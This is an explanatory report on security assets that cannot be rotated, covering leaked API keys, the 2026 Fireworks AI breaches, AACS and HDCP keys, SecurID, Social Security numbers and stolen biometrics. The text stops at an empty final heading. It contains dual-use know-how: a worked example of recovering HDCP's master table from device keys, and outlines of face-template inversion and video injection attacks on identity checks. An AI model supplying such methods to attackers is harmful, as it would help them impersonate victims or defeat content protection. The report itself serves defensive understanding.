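# Security assets that cannot be rotated: biometrics, model weights, memorized data and disclosed capabilities

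## What does it mean to rotate a secret, and what cannot be rotated?

Most computer systems use secrets, such as passwords, cryptographic keys and access tokens, to distinguish authorized users from everyone else. When a secret leaks, the standard remedy is *rotation*. Security engineers replace the secret with a new one and make every system reject the old one, so the stolen copy no longer grants access.

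Some valuable assets cannot be rotated. People whose face or fingerprint data leaks still have the same faces and fingers. A developer whose AI model's *weights* (the numbers it learned in training) are stolen cannot change the thief's copy, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Published models can also contain *memorized* data, meaning training text or images stored closely enough that a user can reproduce them. And once people learn that something is possible, that knowledge cannot be withdrawn. An exposure of this kind is an *irreversible leak*, meaning the owner can neither replace the asset nor recall the copies. The severity of such leaks varies greatly between assets.

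### Rotating an API key

An API key is a long random string that a program sends with each request to an online service. The service has a *verifier*, a system that checks credentials and grants or refuses access. The verifier looks up the string in a list, finds the matching account and serves the request at that account's expense. The string doesn't show who sent it, so a thief with a copy gets the same service as the customer.

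When a customer learns that a key has leaked, the repair goes like this:

1. The service issues a second key for the same account. For the moment both keys work.
2. The customer installs the new key in every program that used the old one.
3. The service strikes the old key from its list, and from then on the verifier refuses it.

*Revocation* means making systems stop accepting a credential, whether or not anyone issues a new one. A company under attack will often revoke the old key first and put up with broken programs until the new key is in place. It can't skip revocation, because if it issues a new key without revoking the old one, a thief who has the old key can still use it.

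A lot of the trouble in rotating a secret comes from installing the new key. Lucidworks (2026), a maker of search software, described an outage that involved no thief. On 5 August 2026 a routine cleanup job began marking live integrations for deletion, and the system invalidated and recreated credentials that were still in use. The programs that needed the new credentials didn't have them. On 7 August the company declared a top-severity incident. It later found that the same fault had invalidated the tokens inside widgets that customers had embedded.

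A company that suffers a breach may also be unable to complete the repair itself. According to its *Security Notice* (2026), AI Stats responded to a breach at Vercel, a hosting provider, by replacing its own internal secrets and invalidating the old values, but it left customers to rotate the keys they managed themselves. Braintrust, an AI software company, was in a similar position in May 2026. SecurityWeek reported that an intruder had probably reached keys that Braintrust's customers use to access AI models. Braintrust rotated its own secrets at once but could only recommend that customers rotate theirs, because the verifiers for those keys belonged to the AI providers and the accounts belonged to the customers.

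### What rotation depends on

An API key makes rotation look easier than it is, since it happens to meet every requirement. There are four of them:

- **The value was arbitrary.** Any other random string would have served as well, so the service can simply pick another.
- **Someone controls every verifier.** If even one system goes on accepting the old value, the thief can use that one.
- **Someone can get the new value to all the legitimate users.** Otherwise revocation locks out the owners along with the thief.
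- **The harm passes only through the verifier.** The stolen string does nothing by itself. It has to go to a system that can refuse it.

The conditions for rotation can fail separately. A person's date of birth is not arbitrary. A manufacturer that has built one key into a million devices may have no way of reaching those devices. When thousands of banks, employers and clinics accept an identity number, nobody is in charge of all these verifiers.

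The requirement about harm is the least obvious, and even a perfectly random string can fail it. Suppose a thief copies a set of encrypted files in March and steals the decryption key in April. The owner can generate a new key and encrypt the files again, but the thief's copy still opens with the old key. The thief can decrypt it on their own computer, where no verifier can reject that key. Changing the key therefore protects only files the thief has not already copied.

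### Credentials and content

That example suggests that why an asset is worth stealing matters more than whether it can be changed. *Credentials* are worth stealing because a verifier accepts them. Other assets, which this report calls *content*, are worth stealing for themselves, and the harm is done once a thief has them, because whoever has them can read, run, sell or act on them.

When a credential can't be changed, the defender can still change how it is checked. A bank that learns its customers' fingerprints have leaked can stop accepting fingerprints or require a second proof alongside them, and either change makes the stolen fingerprints less useful to the thief. Defenders don't have this option with leaked content, because a thief can use the content without passing a check.

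A face can be both a credential and content. It is a credential when it unlocks a phone or a bank account. The system compares what its camera captures with a *biometric template*, the numbers it computed from the face at enrolment, and the operator can tighten that comparison or stop using it. A photograph with a name attached is also content. Anyone who has it can pick the person out in other photographs or in a crowd, and no bank or phone maker can prevent that. A breach of face or fingerprint data can therefore leave people identifiable even after engineers have fixed the login system.

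Model weights are content, whereas the login that guards them is a credential. A thief who steals a customer's API key still depends on the developer's servers and loses access when the developer revokes the key, but one who steals the weights can run the model on other machines without ever contacting the developer again. Changing the login after such a theft is worth doing because it will keep the next thief out, but it has no effect on the copy already stolen.

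Memorized data is content too, except when it is a credential. If a published model reproduces somebody's medical letter, the letter cannot be made secret again. But when the model reproduces an API key, the key's owner can revoke it, which makes the memorized string harmless even though every copy of the model still contains it. Whether memorized data can be rotated depends on what the data is for, not where it is stored.

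A disclosed capability, meaning the knowledge that something can be done and perhaps a hint of how, is pure content, without even a file to delete. Sometimes other people can make the knowledge useless, as when software makers repair a publicized flaw. They do this by changing what the knowledge applies to, and the person who disclosed it may have no part in the change.

The line between credentials and content is partly a matter of habit. A driver's licence number is only a fact about someone until businesses start treating knowledge of it as proof of identity, which makes it a credential, and a bad one. Businesses that turn a fact into a credential in this way can also stop relying on it.

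### How much a leak costs

A small model makes the comparison between assets more exact. Let *v*(*t*) be the misuse value on day *t*, here meaning what the holder's use of the asset costs its victims that day. Let *T* be the asset's *shelf life*, the number of days it stays useful to whoever holds it. The total harm is the daily value, summed over the shelf life:

*H* = *v*(1) + *v*(2) + … + *v*(*T*)

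If the daily value is constant, this is just *v* × *T*.

Criminals steal keys to a company's language-model account and use or resell the access, and the victim gets the bill. Google's security researchers call this LLMjacking. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, said that in 2026 it saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals that reached $1 million at some organisations before they revoked the access (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

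If a stolen key costs its owner $100,000 a day and the owner revokes it after three days, the loss stops at $300,000. At the same rate, the loss would reach $1 million in ten days, though Mandiant's two figures may not come from the same victim.

At the same daily value, an asset that nobody can revoke would cost $36.5 million in the first year, and the losses would continue. Few leaked assets stay so lucrative, so a fairer comparison assumes the asset is worth a hundredth as much to the thief, or $1,000 a day. The total loss then overtakes that from the stolen key on day 301. If the asset's value halves every year, as it might for something that slowly goes out of date, the total still overtakes the key's after about fifteen months and levels off near $527,000. If the value halves every *month*, the total never reaches $45,000, much less than the loss from the key.

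So an irreversible leak isn't automatically a catastrophe. The harm depends on how the asset's shelf life ends. Rotation ends it at once, on a day the owner chooses. Without rotation, the asset may become obsolete, somebody else may fix whatever made it useful, or it may stay useful for as long as the victim lives. When a key leaks, the owner's main task is to notice quickly, because each day saved prevents a full day of misuse. When nobody can revoke the asset, noticing on day three instead of day thirty may change very little, and the owner's remaining option is to lower *v* by making each day of possession less profitable.

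The model is crude. Some harm happens all at once, as when a stranger reads a private letter, so nearly all of the sum falls on a single day. A thief may also sell copies, in which case *v* rises with the number of holders before it falls. Much of what people lose in a leak also has no sensible price per day.

### The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

Breaches rarely involve only one kind of asset. In the autumn of 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs openly available AI models for more than 10,000 customers, lost both credentials and content in a single breach.

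On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company's first bulletin described a fairly narrow loss. In a limited number of customer accounts, the intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs, which included API keys and tokens that customers had stored there. Fireworks had no evidence at that point of access to customers' models or datasets. If that had been the full extent of the breach, rotating credentials would have dealt with most of it.

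Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes Fireworks as saying on 9 November that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". A second intrusion began with a security incident on 23 October at an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later, an intruder used that incident to get into the machines and run an unauthorised job, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter said tens of thousands of files were taken in the second intrusion. Fireworks blames a criminal group that engages in LLMjacking. If that is right, the thieves were probably looking for credentials and took the other content because they came across it.

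Three customers then reported their own losses. The coding tool Cursor did so in *An update on our recent security incident*, the workspace software company Notion in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), and Uber in filings with state authorities. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) details Uber's loss.

| What the intruders reached | Company that reported it | Could anyone rotate it? |
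|---|---|---|
| API keys, tokens and other stored secrets | Fireworks | Yes, key by key, wherever each key's issuer can refuse it |
| Access key to a Cursor storage bucket | Cursor | Yes; Cursor deactivated it |
| Billing addresses, invoices, payment history | Fireworks | No |
| Customer datasets | Fireworks | No, apart from any credentials inside them |
| Incomplete model weights | Fireworks | No |
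| Records of coding-agent sessions, archived source code, support emails | Cursor | No, apart from the credentials inside them |
| AI chat transcripts | Notion | No, apart from credentials that users had pasted in |
| Driver's licence images, names, home addresses, birth dates, licence numbers | Uber | Only the licence number, if a state agrees to issue a new one |

Fireworks doesn't store payment card numbers, which are about the only part of a billing record that a bank can replace within days. According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, the data it did hold included billing addresses, invoices, account balances and records of computing use. None of this is very dangerous on its own, but it would help someone write a convincing fake invoice. It will become outdated as customers move and contracts change.

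The weights are harder to judge because "incomplete models" could mean models that customers had only partly trained or files that the intruder had only partly copied. A partly trained model may still work quite well, while a partly copied one may not run at all if a large part of its weights is missing. In either case, the customer can train a better model, but doing so doesn't make the thief's copy any worse.

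Cursor's account is the most instructive of the three because it shows how stolen credentials can expose content that contains more credentials. Cursor had issued Fireworks a key to a read-only storage bucket, which held records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. The attacker got the key and copied data from the bucket. Cursor controlled the verifier, so it was able to disable the key, but a small number of the copied records contained other credentials that nobody had redacted. The attacker used these to get into online tools that Cursor's staff used, and from there into archived source code, customer support data and more credentials, which users had sent to the support team. On 29 October the attacker used one stolen credential to plant a tampered copy of a popular coding extension in Cursor's marketplace. It stayed up for about eleven hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received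 it.

Revoking the bucket key ended the shelf life of that key only. The copied records remained useful for as long as the credentials inside them worked. Cursor eventually rotated every exposed credential it could find, starting with the highest risk, and then every credential in use across its internal systems, including those it had no reason to suspect. It sent affected customers lists of the specific keys to replace and asked the outside services that had issued those keys to revoke them. It also switched off services well beyond what the evidence called for, which temporarily disrupted some features. In the terms of the model, these steps lowered the misuse value of content that Cursor could no longer get back, including the source code and emails, which remain exposed. The last attacker activity that Cursor saw was on 1 November, and its defences blocked it.

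Notion gave its customers the same advice on a smaller scale. The transcripts came from fewer than 1% of its workspaces, and most had no label tying them to a person or company. Notion told those affected to treat the data as exposed and to rotate any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat. It had no equivalent advice for the rest of what they had typed. Notion had also deleted all its data from Fireworks' systems on 4 November, two days after the first warning. This was a sensible precaution against another intruder, but it could not remove any copy already taken.

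The difference between assets that can and cannot be rotated was clearest at Uber. David dates the access to Uber's data to 7 October. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. No alarm had gone off in between because the intruder was using valid credentials. CyberSec24 reports that Uber deleted or changed the credentials, and that they had opened none of its other systems. The credential leak was therefore over in about two days, but the data of 149,346 people is still exposed.

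The licence images also work as credentials, though poor ones. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) reports that a former driver who is suing Fireworks says he uploaded his licence to prove his identity when he signed up to drive. Any other business that accepts an uploaded picture of a licence could accept the stolen images, and neither Uber nor the state that issued the licence can make all of those businesses refuse them. A new licence number would help only where somebody checks the number against the state's current records. Each image also shows the driver's face, which no state can reissue. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) reports that Uber had found no misuse of the data when it notified drivers, and that it offered them free credit monitoring. This monitoring can alert drivers when someone opens an account in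 their name, so it may shorten a fraud that has already begun.

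## What happened when keys built into devices and lifelong identity numbers leaked?

Keys built into devices and the identity numbers that governments give people for life can be replaced, but only in part or at great expense. They fall between an API key, which a customer can replace in minutes, and a face, which nobody can replace. Manufacturers build the keys into disc players, televisions and game consoles, then sell the devices to strangers.

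AACS (the Advanced Access Content System) and HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection) both protect high-definition video. AACS had an elaborate mechanism for excluding leaked keys, while HDCP depended on a single master secret.

### AACS: new discs that exclude leaked keys

AACS encrypts films on Blu-ray discs and on their defunct rival, HD DVD. Players in customers' homes must hold the keys that decrypt the films, so the designers expected some keys to leak and planned for it.

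*Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012), from the licensing body AACS LA, describes how AACS stops leaked player keys from unlocking future discs. Every player gets a set of secret device keys at the factory, and every disc carries a *media key block*, a table of encrypted values. The player applies its device keys to the block to compute the disc's media key, which unlocks the film. When a player's keys leak, AACS LA issues a new block for future discs. Other players can still compute the media key from the new block, but the leaked keys no longer yield it.

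This works because each player can derive the keys of other players but not its own. For example, a branching tree might have four players at its tips, with players 1 and 2 on the left branch and players 3 and 4 on the right. Every tip and branching point has a key. Player 3 can derive every key except those on its own path to the root, which are the keys of its own tip, the right branch and the root.

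- To exclude player 3, AACS LA encrypts the media key under the key of player 3's tip. Players 1, 2 and 4 can all derive that key.
- To exclude players 3 and 4 together, it uses the right branch's key, which only players 1 and 2 can derive.
- To exclude players 2 and 3, which are on different branches, it needs two entries. Each branch has a further set of keys that only its own players hold. One entry uses player 2's key from the left branch's set, so player 1 can read it, and the other uses player 3's key from the right branch's set, so player 4 can.

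The real tree has room for about two billion players, and a block needs 1.28 entries per excluded player on average. AACS LA can exclude a player without contacting any, because new discs carry the change.

Discs already sold keep their old blocks, though. A leaked key still opens every film released before the exclusion, much as a stolen decryption key still opens files the thief has already copied.

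By early 2007, within a year of the first discs, attackers had extracted keys from PC programs that play films, including WinDVD. AACS LA could have excluded those keys at once, but the programs would then have stopped playing new discs for paying customers too. Instead, it had the software makers send out new keys in a free online update before the new discs reached shops.

New keys alone would have helped little, because the attackers could have found them by repeating the same search. *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that the makers of the software players also had to restructure their programs so that attackers would have to start again. That took months, and studios reportedly postponed some releases while they waited.

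The first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due on 22 May 2007, about three months after the first player key appeared online. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) attributes part of the delay to AACS LA's licence agreement, which gave player makers ninety days' notice before an exclusion. Customers who got the discs early confirmed that the leaked keys did not work on them. On 17 May, the Antiguan company SlySoft updated its copying software to handle the new discs. It had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until AACS LA had excluded all the known ones.

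The cryptography worked, but AACS LA responded too slowly. In April 2007, Princeton CITP guessed that attackers would need about three weeks to extract the keys from each new version of the software. If AACS LA then took 90 days to respond, each cycle would last 111 days, and only films released in the first 21 days would get any protection, for three weeks at most. An attacker with a spare key would eliminate even that protection. Later that year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told a congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC) that SlySoft was breaking new key blocks faster than AACS LA could update them.

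An AACS LA spokesman told PC World, in remarks carried by CDRinfo, that each hardware player has its own set of keys, so the organisation can exclude one player without affecting the others. This helps when a single player's keys leak, but much less when someone finds a flaw common to a whole model, because the same method will extract the keys from the next unit.

### HDCP: one matrix behind every key

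HDCP protects video a step later, on the cable between the player and the television. Intel developed it, and an Intel subsidiary issues the keys. Each device has a public key and a private key. When two devices connect, they exchange public keys, and each combines the one it receives with its own private key. Both get the same secret number, which they use to encrypt the video.

*A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that the private keys reveal the master secret used to generate them. That secret is equivalent to a symmetric table of 40 rows and 40 columns. A public key is a row of twenty 0s and twenty 1s, and its private key is the sum of the table columns in the same positions as the 1s.

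A table of three rows and three columns is enough to show the problem. Let its columns be (2, 5, 1), (5, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 6), which are also its rows. The authority issues keys to three devices:

| Device | Public key | Columns added | Private key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 0 | first and second | (7, 8, 5) |
| B | 1 0 1 | first and third | (3, 9, 7) |
| C | 0 1 1 | second and third | (6, 7, 10) |

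Suppose A and B connect. A adds the entries of its private key at the positions where B's public key has a 1, and gets 7 + 5 = 12. B does the same with A's public key and gets 3 + 9 = 12. In general, a device with public key *v* has the private key *Mv*, where *M* is the table. The two devices compute *v*<sub>B</sub> · *Mv*<sub>A</sub> and *v*<sub>A</sub> · *Mv*<sub>B</sub>, which are equal whenever *M* is symmetric.

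Now suppose an attacker has all three private keys. A's key plus B's key minus C's key is twice the first column:

(7 + 3 − 6, 8 + 9 − 7, 5 + 7 − 10) = (4, 10, 2)

Half of that is the first column, (2, 5, 1). Subtracting it from A's key leaves the second column, (5, 3, 4), and subtracting it from B's key leaves the third, (1, 4, 6), so the attacker now has the authority's whole secret.

They can use it to make a device D that the authority never approved. If D's public key is 1 1 1, its private key is the sum of all three columns, (8, 12, 11). When D connects to A, D computes 8 + 12 = 20 and A computes 7 + 8 + 5 = 20, so A accepts D. *HDCP Conspiracy Attack* (2006), a programmer's demonstration, uses an even simpler case in which each public key contains a single 1. Each private key is then a column of the table, so there are no equations to solve.

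The real calculation has forty unknown columns and keeps only remainders after division by 2<sup>56</sup>, but the method is the same, and it takes a few seconds on a desktop computer. The attacker needs forty private keys whose public keys are sufficiently independent. Crosby and colleagues found that forty random keys meet this requirement 29.5% of the time, and that a batch of 44 contains forty that do 94% of the time. Devices send their public keys to anyone who asks, so an attacker can check for independence before opening any of them. A licensed manufacturer could get private keys more easily by buying 10,000 key pairs for $16,000.

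HDCP did have revocation, with players checking the other device's public key against a blacklist. But a blacklist can only include keys already known to be bad, and anyone with the master table can make new keys. AACS doesn't have this weakness, because AACS LA can write a block that excludes any combination of players, however many keys an attacker collects. AACS LA has secrets of its own, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's talk listed their loss among the few things that could break AACS permanently, though it called this unlikely.

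The designers of HDCP invented their own scheme so that it would fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates, a very small part of a chip. Crosby and colleagues recommended replacing it with standard cryptography. They also considered a smaller fix, in which the authority would sign each public key. This would stop attackers from inventing new keys, but not from eavesdropping on existing devices or cloning them.

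None of this seems to have worried the film industry much. Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) reported no sign that the paper had changed the industry's plans. In September 2010 somebody posted the master table online, and Intel confirmed within days that it was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. In *The master key*, a talk from December 2024, segher and Wanda say that they computed the table themselves from public sources, using cheap hardware, though people often call it a leak. If so, greater secrecy at Intel would not have prevented it.

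Intel couldn't issue a new table because a television with a key from the new table couldn't have communicated with a disc player with a key from the old one. According to TechSpot, Intel said several hundred licensees would keep using HDCP and that it could sue anyone who sold a device exploiting the key. The damage was also modest. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* said HDCP no longer worked as a security system but expected little change for consumers, and people who wanted to copy films could already attack the discs directly.

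The replacement, HDCP 2, is a separate protocol built on standard cryptography. Intel's *HDCP 2.3 RX Architecture* describes a receiver that holds its own private key and a certificate for the matching public key. Work on the new protocol had begun before 2010. Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012) reported finding no serious public review of version 2.1. Analysis that year revealed a flaw that allowed a connection's secret key to be recovered, and version 2.2 fixed it.

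Old devices remained a problem even then, because the 2010 table is still useful when a new player uses the old protocol to send video to an old television. The newer versions let studios mark a film so that players won't send it over the older protocol. In 2015 Warner Bros. and Intel's subsidiary sued LegendSky, which sold a converter for protected video. LegendSky argued that its product only converted the new protection to the old kind, and the parties settled the following year.

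### SecurID: a rotation by post

RSA, then the security division of the storage company EMC, had the kind of control over its keys that Intel lacked. It sold SecurID tokens, small devices that show a login code that changes about once a minute. Each token computes the code from a *seed*, a secret number stored inside it. The employer's login server holds the same seed and computes the same code to check the one the user enters.

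In March 2011 intruders broke into RSA. The company didn't say exactly what they took. Sophos said they might have taken the seeds of every token made to date and the records showing which customer had which token. A thief with both could work out an employee's codes without touching the token. On 2 June RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011).

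RSA then offered to replace its tokens, about 40 million of which were in use. Its chairman, Art Coviello, said the company was ready to do so for "virtually every customer we have". eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack* cites an analyst's estimate of $1.30 per token. At that price, replacing all of them would cost $52 million. Infosecurity Magazine reports that EMC spent $66 million on replacing tokens and monitoring customers' transactions. It is unclear how many tokens RSA replaced, because, according to Sophos, it planned to offer some customers extra checks on suspicious logins instead.

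For customers who swapped their tokens, this was an ordinary rotation, slowed by the time it took to mail the new ones. The seeds were arbitrary numbers, and each token had to work only with a server run by the customer's own employer, so a bank could change all its tokens in a month without asking anyone else. Intel would have had to get households to replace millions of televisions and players that all needed to work with one another. The main delay at RSA was in deciding to offer replacements, which took nearly three months after the break-in. The old seeds kept working throughout that time.

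Some customers left, and eWeek reported plans to move several to Cryptocard, a smaller rival that gave customers more control over how their codes were generated. A thief can't steal every customer's seeds from a supplier that doesn't hold them.

### PlayStation 5: keys fixed in a chip

Sony may now have a problem closer to Intel's. According to The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026), somebody published keys from the PlayStation 5's boot ROM on 31 December 2025. The boot ROM is the permanent memory that holds the first code the console runs. The evidence is thin, since several press reports rely on that blog and Sony doesn't appear to have confirmed the leak.

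If the keys are genuine, they let people decrypt the console's bootloader, the program that starts the rest of the system, and search it for flaws. They don't unlock a console on their own, but Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped* (2026) says they make later attacks easier. The keys are part of the processor, and Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* explains that Sony could change them only by putting new chips in future consoles. TechSpot suggests it may eventually do so.

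Such a revision would protect new consoles but leave millions of old ones unchanged. Unlike AACS LA, Sony can't exclude the old keys from new software without also excluding early customers, because an old console can only open a bootloader encrypted for the key it has. Sony can still fix flaws in any software it can update, but anyone with the leaked keys can probably also read any update that old consoles can decrypt.

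### Social Security numbers: a new number with the old one attached

Sony designs every PlayStation, but no single organisation controls the systems that accept a US Social Security number. The government introduced the number in 1936 to track workers' earnings. Banks, employers and lenders later used it to identify people, and many came to treat knowing the number as evidence that someone was its owner.

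The Social Security Administration issues new numbers sparingly. According to the Federal Trade Commission's page *Do You Need a New Social Security Number?*, an applicant must face harassment, abuse or grave danger under the old number, or prove that someone has stolen it and that the misuse is causing significant, continuing harm. A leak alone isn't enough, so the victim has to wait until misuse causes harm and then document it.

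Even people who get a new Social Security number can't fully retire the old one. The Social Security Administration (2012) warned that a new number probably won't solve all of a victim's problems, because tax authorities, motor vehicle agencies, banks and credit bureaus keep records under the old one. Credit bureaus also use the old number, together with other personal details, to find a person's file. A thief with that number may still be able to reach the file if a bureau links it to the new one, but without the link the victim can lose the benefit of years of good credit. Creators' *Identity Theft*, a column from April 2026, still describes a new number as a last resort and warns that it creates new problems for some people.

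The more promising proposal is to let people keep their numbers but stop accepting those numbers as proof of identity. Banks and agencies would still use them to tell one John Smith from another. To check that a caller is John Smith, they would ask for something they can replace, such as a security key or a login that the customer set up in person. Leaked numbers, including the millions already exposed, would then be of little use to a thief. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, gave the idea some official support in October 2017, after the breach at the credit bureau Equifax, when he said that the number had outlived its usefulness.

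Cost and the need for coordination make it hard for businesses to stop accepting Social Security numbers as proof of identity. The United States has no universal digital identity that a lender could ask for instead, so each business has to build or buy its own check, and some honest applicants will fail it or give up. The business pays for a stricter check, while much of the harm from a lax one falls on people who may never have been its customers. A victim also gains little when one bank stops accepting the number if another lender will still use it to open an account.

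## What can a thief do with a stolen face or fingerprint?

Businesses that stop accepting Social Security numbers as proof of identity often use a face or a fingerprint instead. What a thief can do with a stolen one depends on the form in which it leaks. People and almost any software can use a raw image, such as a photograph or a fingertip scan, but only matching software can use a biometric template directly. A scan of an identity document links a face to a name, a birth date, a home address and an official number, so a thief can identify the person without any software.

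### How a face becomes a list of numbers

Face recognition systems use a neural network, known as an extractor, to turn a photograph into a numerical template. Engineers usually train an extractor by collecting photographs labelled with people's identities and adjusting the network until it can pick out the right person for each photograph (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *GMoE-FTI*). A well-trained extractor produces similar templates for two photographs of the same person and dissimilar templates for different people, even if those people were not in the collection. Fingerprint templates serve the same purpose but describe the ridges and valleys of a fingertip.

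To compare two templates, many systems scale each list of numbers to length 1, multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results. The total is the *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical templates and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Real templates have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose a customer enrols with a photograph whose template is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The next day, a new photograph of the customer gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a stranger's gives (0, 0.6, 0.8).

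- Customer: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96
- Stranger: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48

If the operator sets the threshold at 0.7, the system accepts the customer and rejects the stranger. Real thresholds can be much lower, because two unrelated lists of several hundred numbers are rarely very similar. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) uses 0.1051 for ArcFace and 0.1111 for AdaFace, two widely used extractors. At those settings, the system wrongly accepts strangers about as often as it wrongly rejects the right person.

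A thief needs every character of a password, but only needs a face that scores above the system's threshold. Operators can raise the threshold, but the system will then turn away more of their customers. They measure its strictness by the *false match rate*, the share of attempts by the wrong person that the system accepts. According to *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026), most research on impersonation has assumed a rate of about one in a thousand. The US standards agency NIST reports results at one in a million. Amazon advises police who use Rekognition, its face recognition service, to require a confidence score of at least 99 out of 100.

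### Rebuilding a face from its template

Many systems store a template, which is a mathematical function of the trait, instead of the trait itself. Researchers have shown that, at least for faces, the original can be reconstructed from the template. The security expert Bruce Schneier had written in *Stealing Fingerprints* (Schneier on Security, 2015) that nobody could do this. According to *DiffMI* (2025), companies frequently leave templates unencrypted because they consider them "non-sensitive".

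The method is called template inversion. *LBFTI* (2026) describes an attacker who needs the leaked template and a way to submit photographs to the extractor that produced it and get templates back. The attacker submits many photographs of other people and uses the returned templates to train a second network to generate a face from a template. They don't need to know how the extractor works internally. Recent versions start with a network that already generates realistic faces, so the attacker only has to teach it which face goes with which template.

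Kim and colleagues list seven earlier inversion attacks in which the recognition system, set to a false match rate of one in a thousand, accepted between 94% and 98% of the rebuilt faces. Attackers who knew the extractor's internals did no better than those who could only submit photographs, so keeping the software's design secret seems to be a weak defence. Another attack succeeded 73% of the time at the stricter rate of one in ten thousand, but it used a different method, so the threshold may not explain the whole drop.

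These figures also depend on which photograph the rebuilt face has to match. *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) distinguishes between matching the photograph that produced the template and matching another photograph of the same person. Matching the original photograph is like attacking the breached system, whose operator can shut it down or enrol everyone again. Matching another photograph is more like trying the stolen face at a bank that may not know about the breach. The test in *From Measurement to Mitigation* is closer to the bank example, because it counts a rebuilt face as a success only if a different extractor accepts it.

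Until recently a thief also had to know which extractor had produced the stolen templates, because an inverter trained on one type of template produced the wrong person's face when given another. Shen and colleagues trained a single inverter on five types of template and tested it on seven others it had not seen. They report an average gain of 40% in acceptance over earlier inverters. An unusual template format therefore gives a company less protection after a theft than it did a year ago.

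Some attackers may not need a breach. Kim and colleagues attacked Rekognition without a leaked template, using the scores it returned when they compared other faces with the enrolled one. Each score roughly measures how close the target's template is to a known one. With 100 scores per person, they produced faces that Rekognition accepted 92.8% of the time at the recommended threshold of 99. Against openly available extractors, their success rate ranged from 33% to 89% at a false match rate of one in a million. An operator can make this attack much harder by returning only a yes or no instead of a score.

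In all these tests, the researchers gave the rebuilt faces to the software as image files, so the faces did not have to work in front of a camera or pass a bank app's check for a living person. The percentages measure how well a thief can recover a face, which is only part of breaking into an account.

### Using a stolen trait to get past a check

In a *presentation attack*, the thief shows the sensor a fake trait, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a moulded finger. Schneier notes that hackers fooled Apple's first iPhone fingerprint reader within days of its release. According to Scientific American's *What Could Criminals Do with 5.6 Million Fingerprint Files?*, they painstakingly copied physical fingerprints rather than using stolen data, and the phone's fingerprint records never left the device. A thief with a stolen file would not need to find a print on a glass, but would still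 have to make the fake finger and bring it to the right phone or door, which makes it hard to attack many people at once.

In an *injection attack*, the thief bypasses the sensor and feeds forged images or data into the system in place of what the camera captured. This is a particular problem for businesses that check customers remotely, because the customer owns the camera. AI tools can turn a single photograph into a video of a face that blinks, turns and speaks, and a thief can send that video to a bank's app as though it came from the phone's camera. The thief doesn't have to make a mask or travel, so a method that works against one account may work against thousands.

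Thieves can also use stolen traits to open accounts in a victim's name, even at companies the victim has never used. A typical online application requires a picture of a driver's licence and a short video of the applicant, and the company compares the two faces. A thief with a stolen licence scan can submit the scan and make the video from its photograph. The faces will match because they come from the same picture, so the company's remaining protection is its *liveness check*, which looks for signs of a living person in front of a real camera.

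Biometric Update's *From face biometrics to ID forgeries, lax data security fuels ID fraud* describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media into the sale of faces on the dark web for financial and identity fraud. Fraudsters sometimes paid people to take new photographs and videos of themselves, even though millions of stolen photographs were presumably available for less. This suggests that an old photograph isn't always good enough.

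In each of these attacks the thief has to get something past a verifier, so whoever runs the verifier can still tighten the check.

### Identifying people who need to stay unknown

Thieves can also use a stolen database to identify a stranger. They run the matching themselves, so no verifier can refuse them. They compute a template from the stranger's photograph, compare it with a template for every face in the database and look at the closest matches.

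A face search of a driver's licence database can return many wrong names. In a database of 13 million people, a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 13 wrong names, along with the right one if the person is there. A rate of one in a thousand would produce about 13,000. But a licence also lists an age, a height and a home address. Someone who photographed a stranger in Baton Rouge could narrow the candidates to people of about the right age who live nearby, and might have only one or two left to check by hand.

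A stolen face or fingerprint matters most to people whose safety depends on anonymity, such as undercover police officers, intelligence staff and people hiding from a violent partner. Someone in hiding can change their name and move, but if their new licence leaks, a person with one photograph of them may be able to match it to the licence and find the new address. A government with American officials' stolen fingerprints could compare them with the prints it takes from travellers at the border and recognise an official travelling under another name.

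A leaked template can help with this too. The thief can compare it directly with other templates from the same extractor, or rebuild a face from it and use that face with any software.

### What leaked between 2015 and 2026

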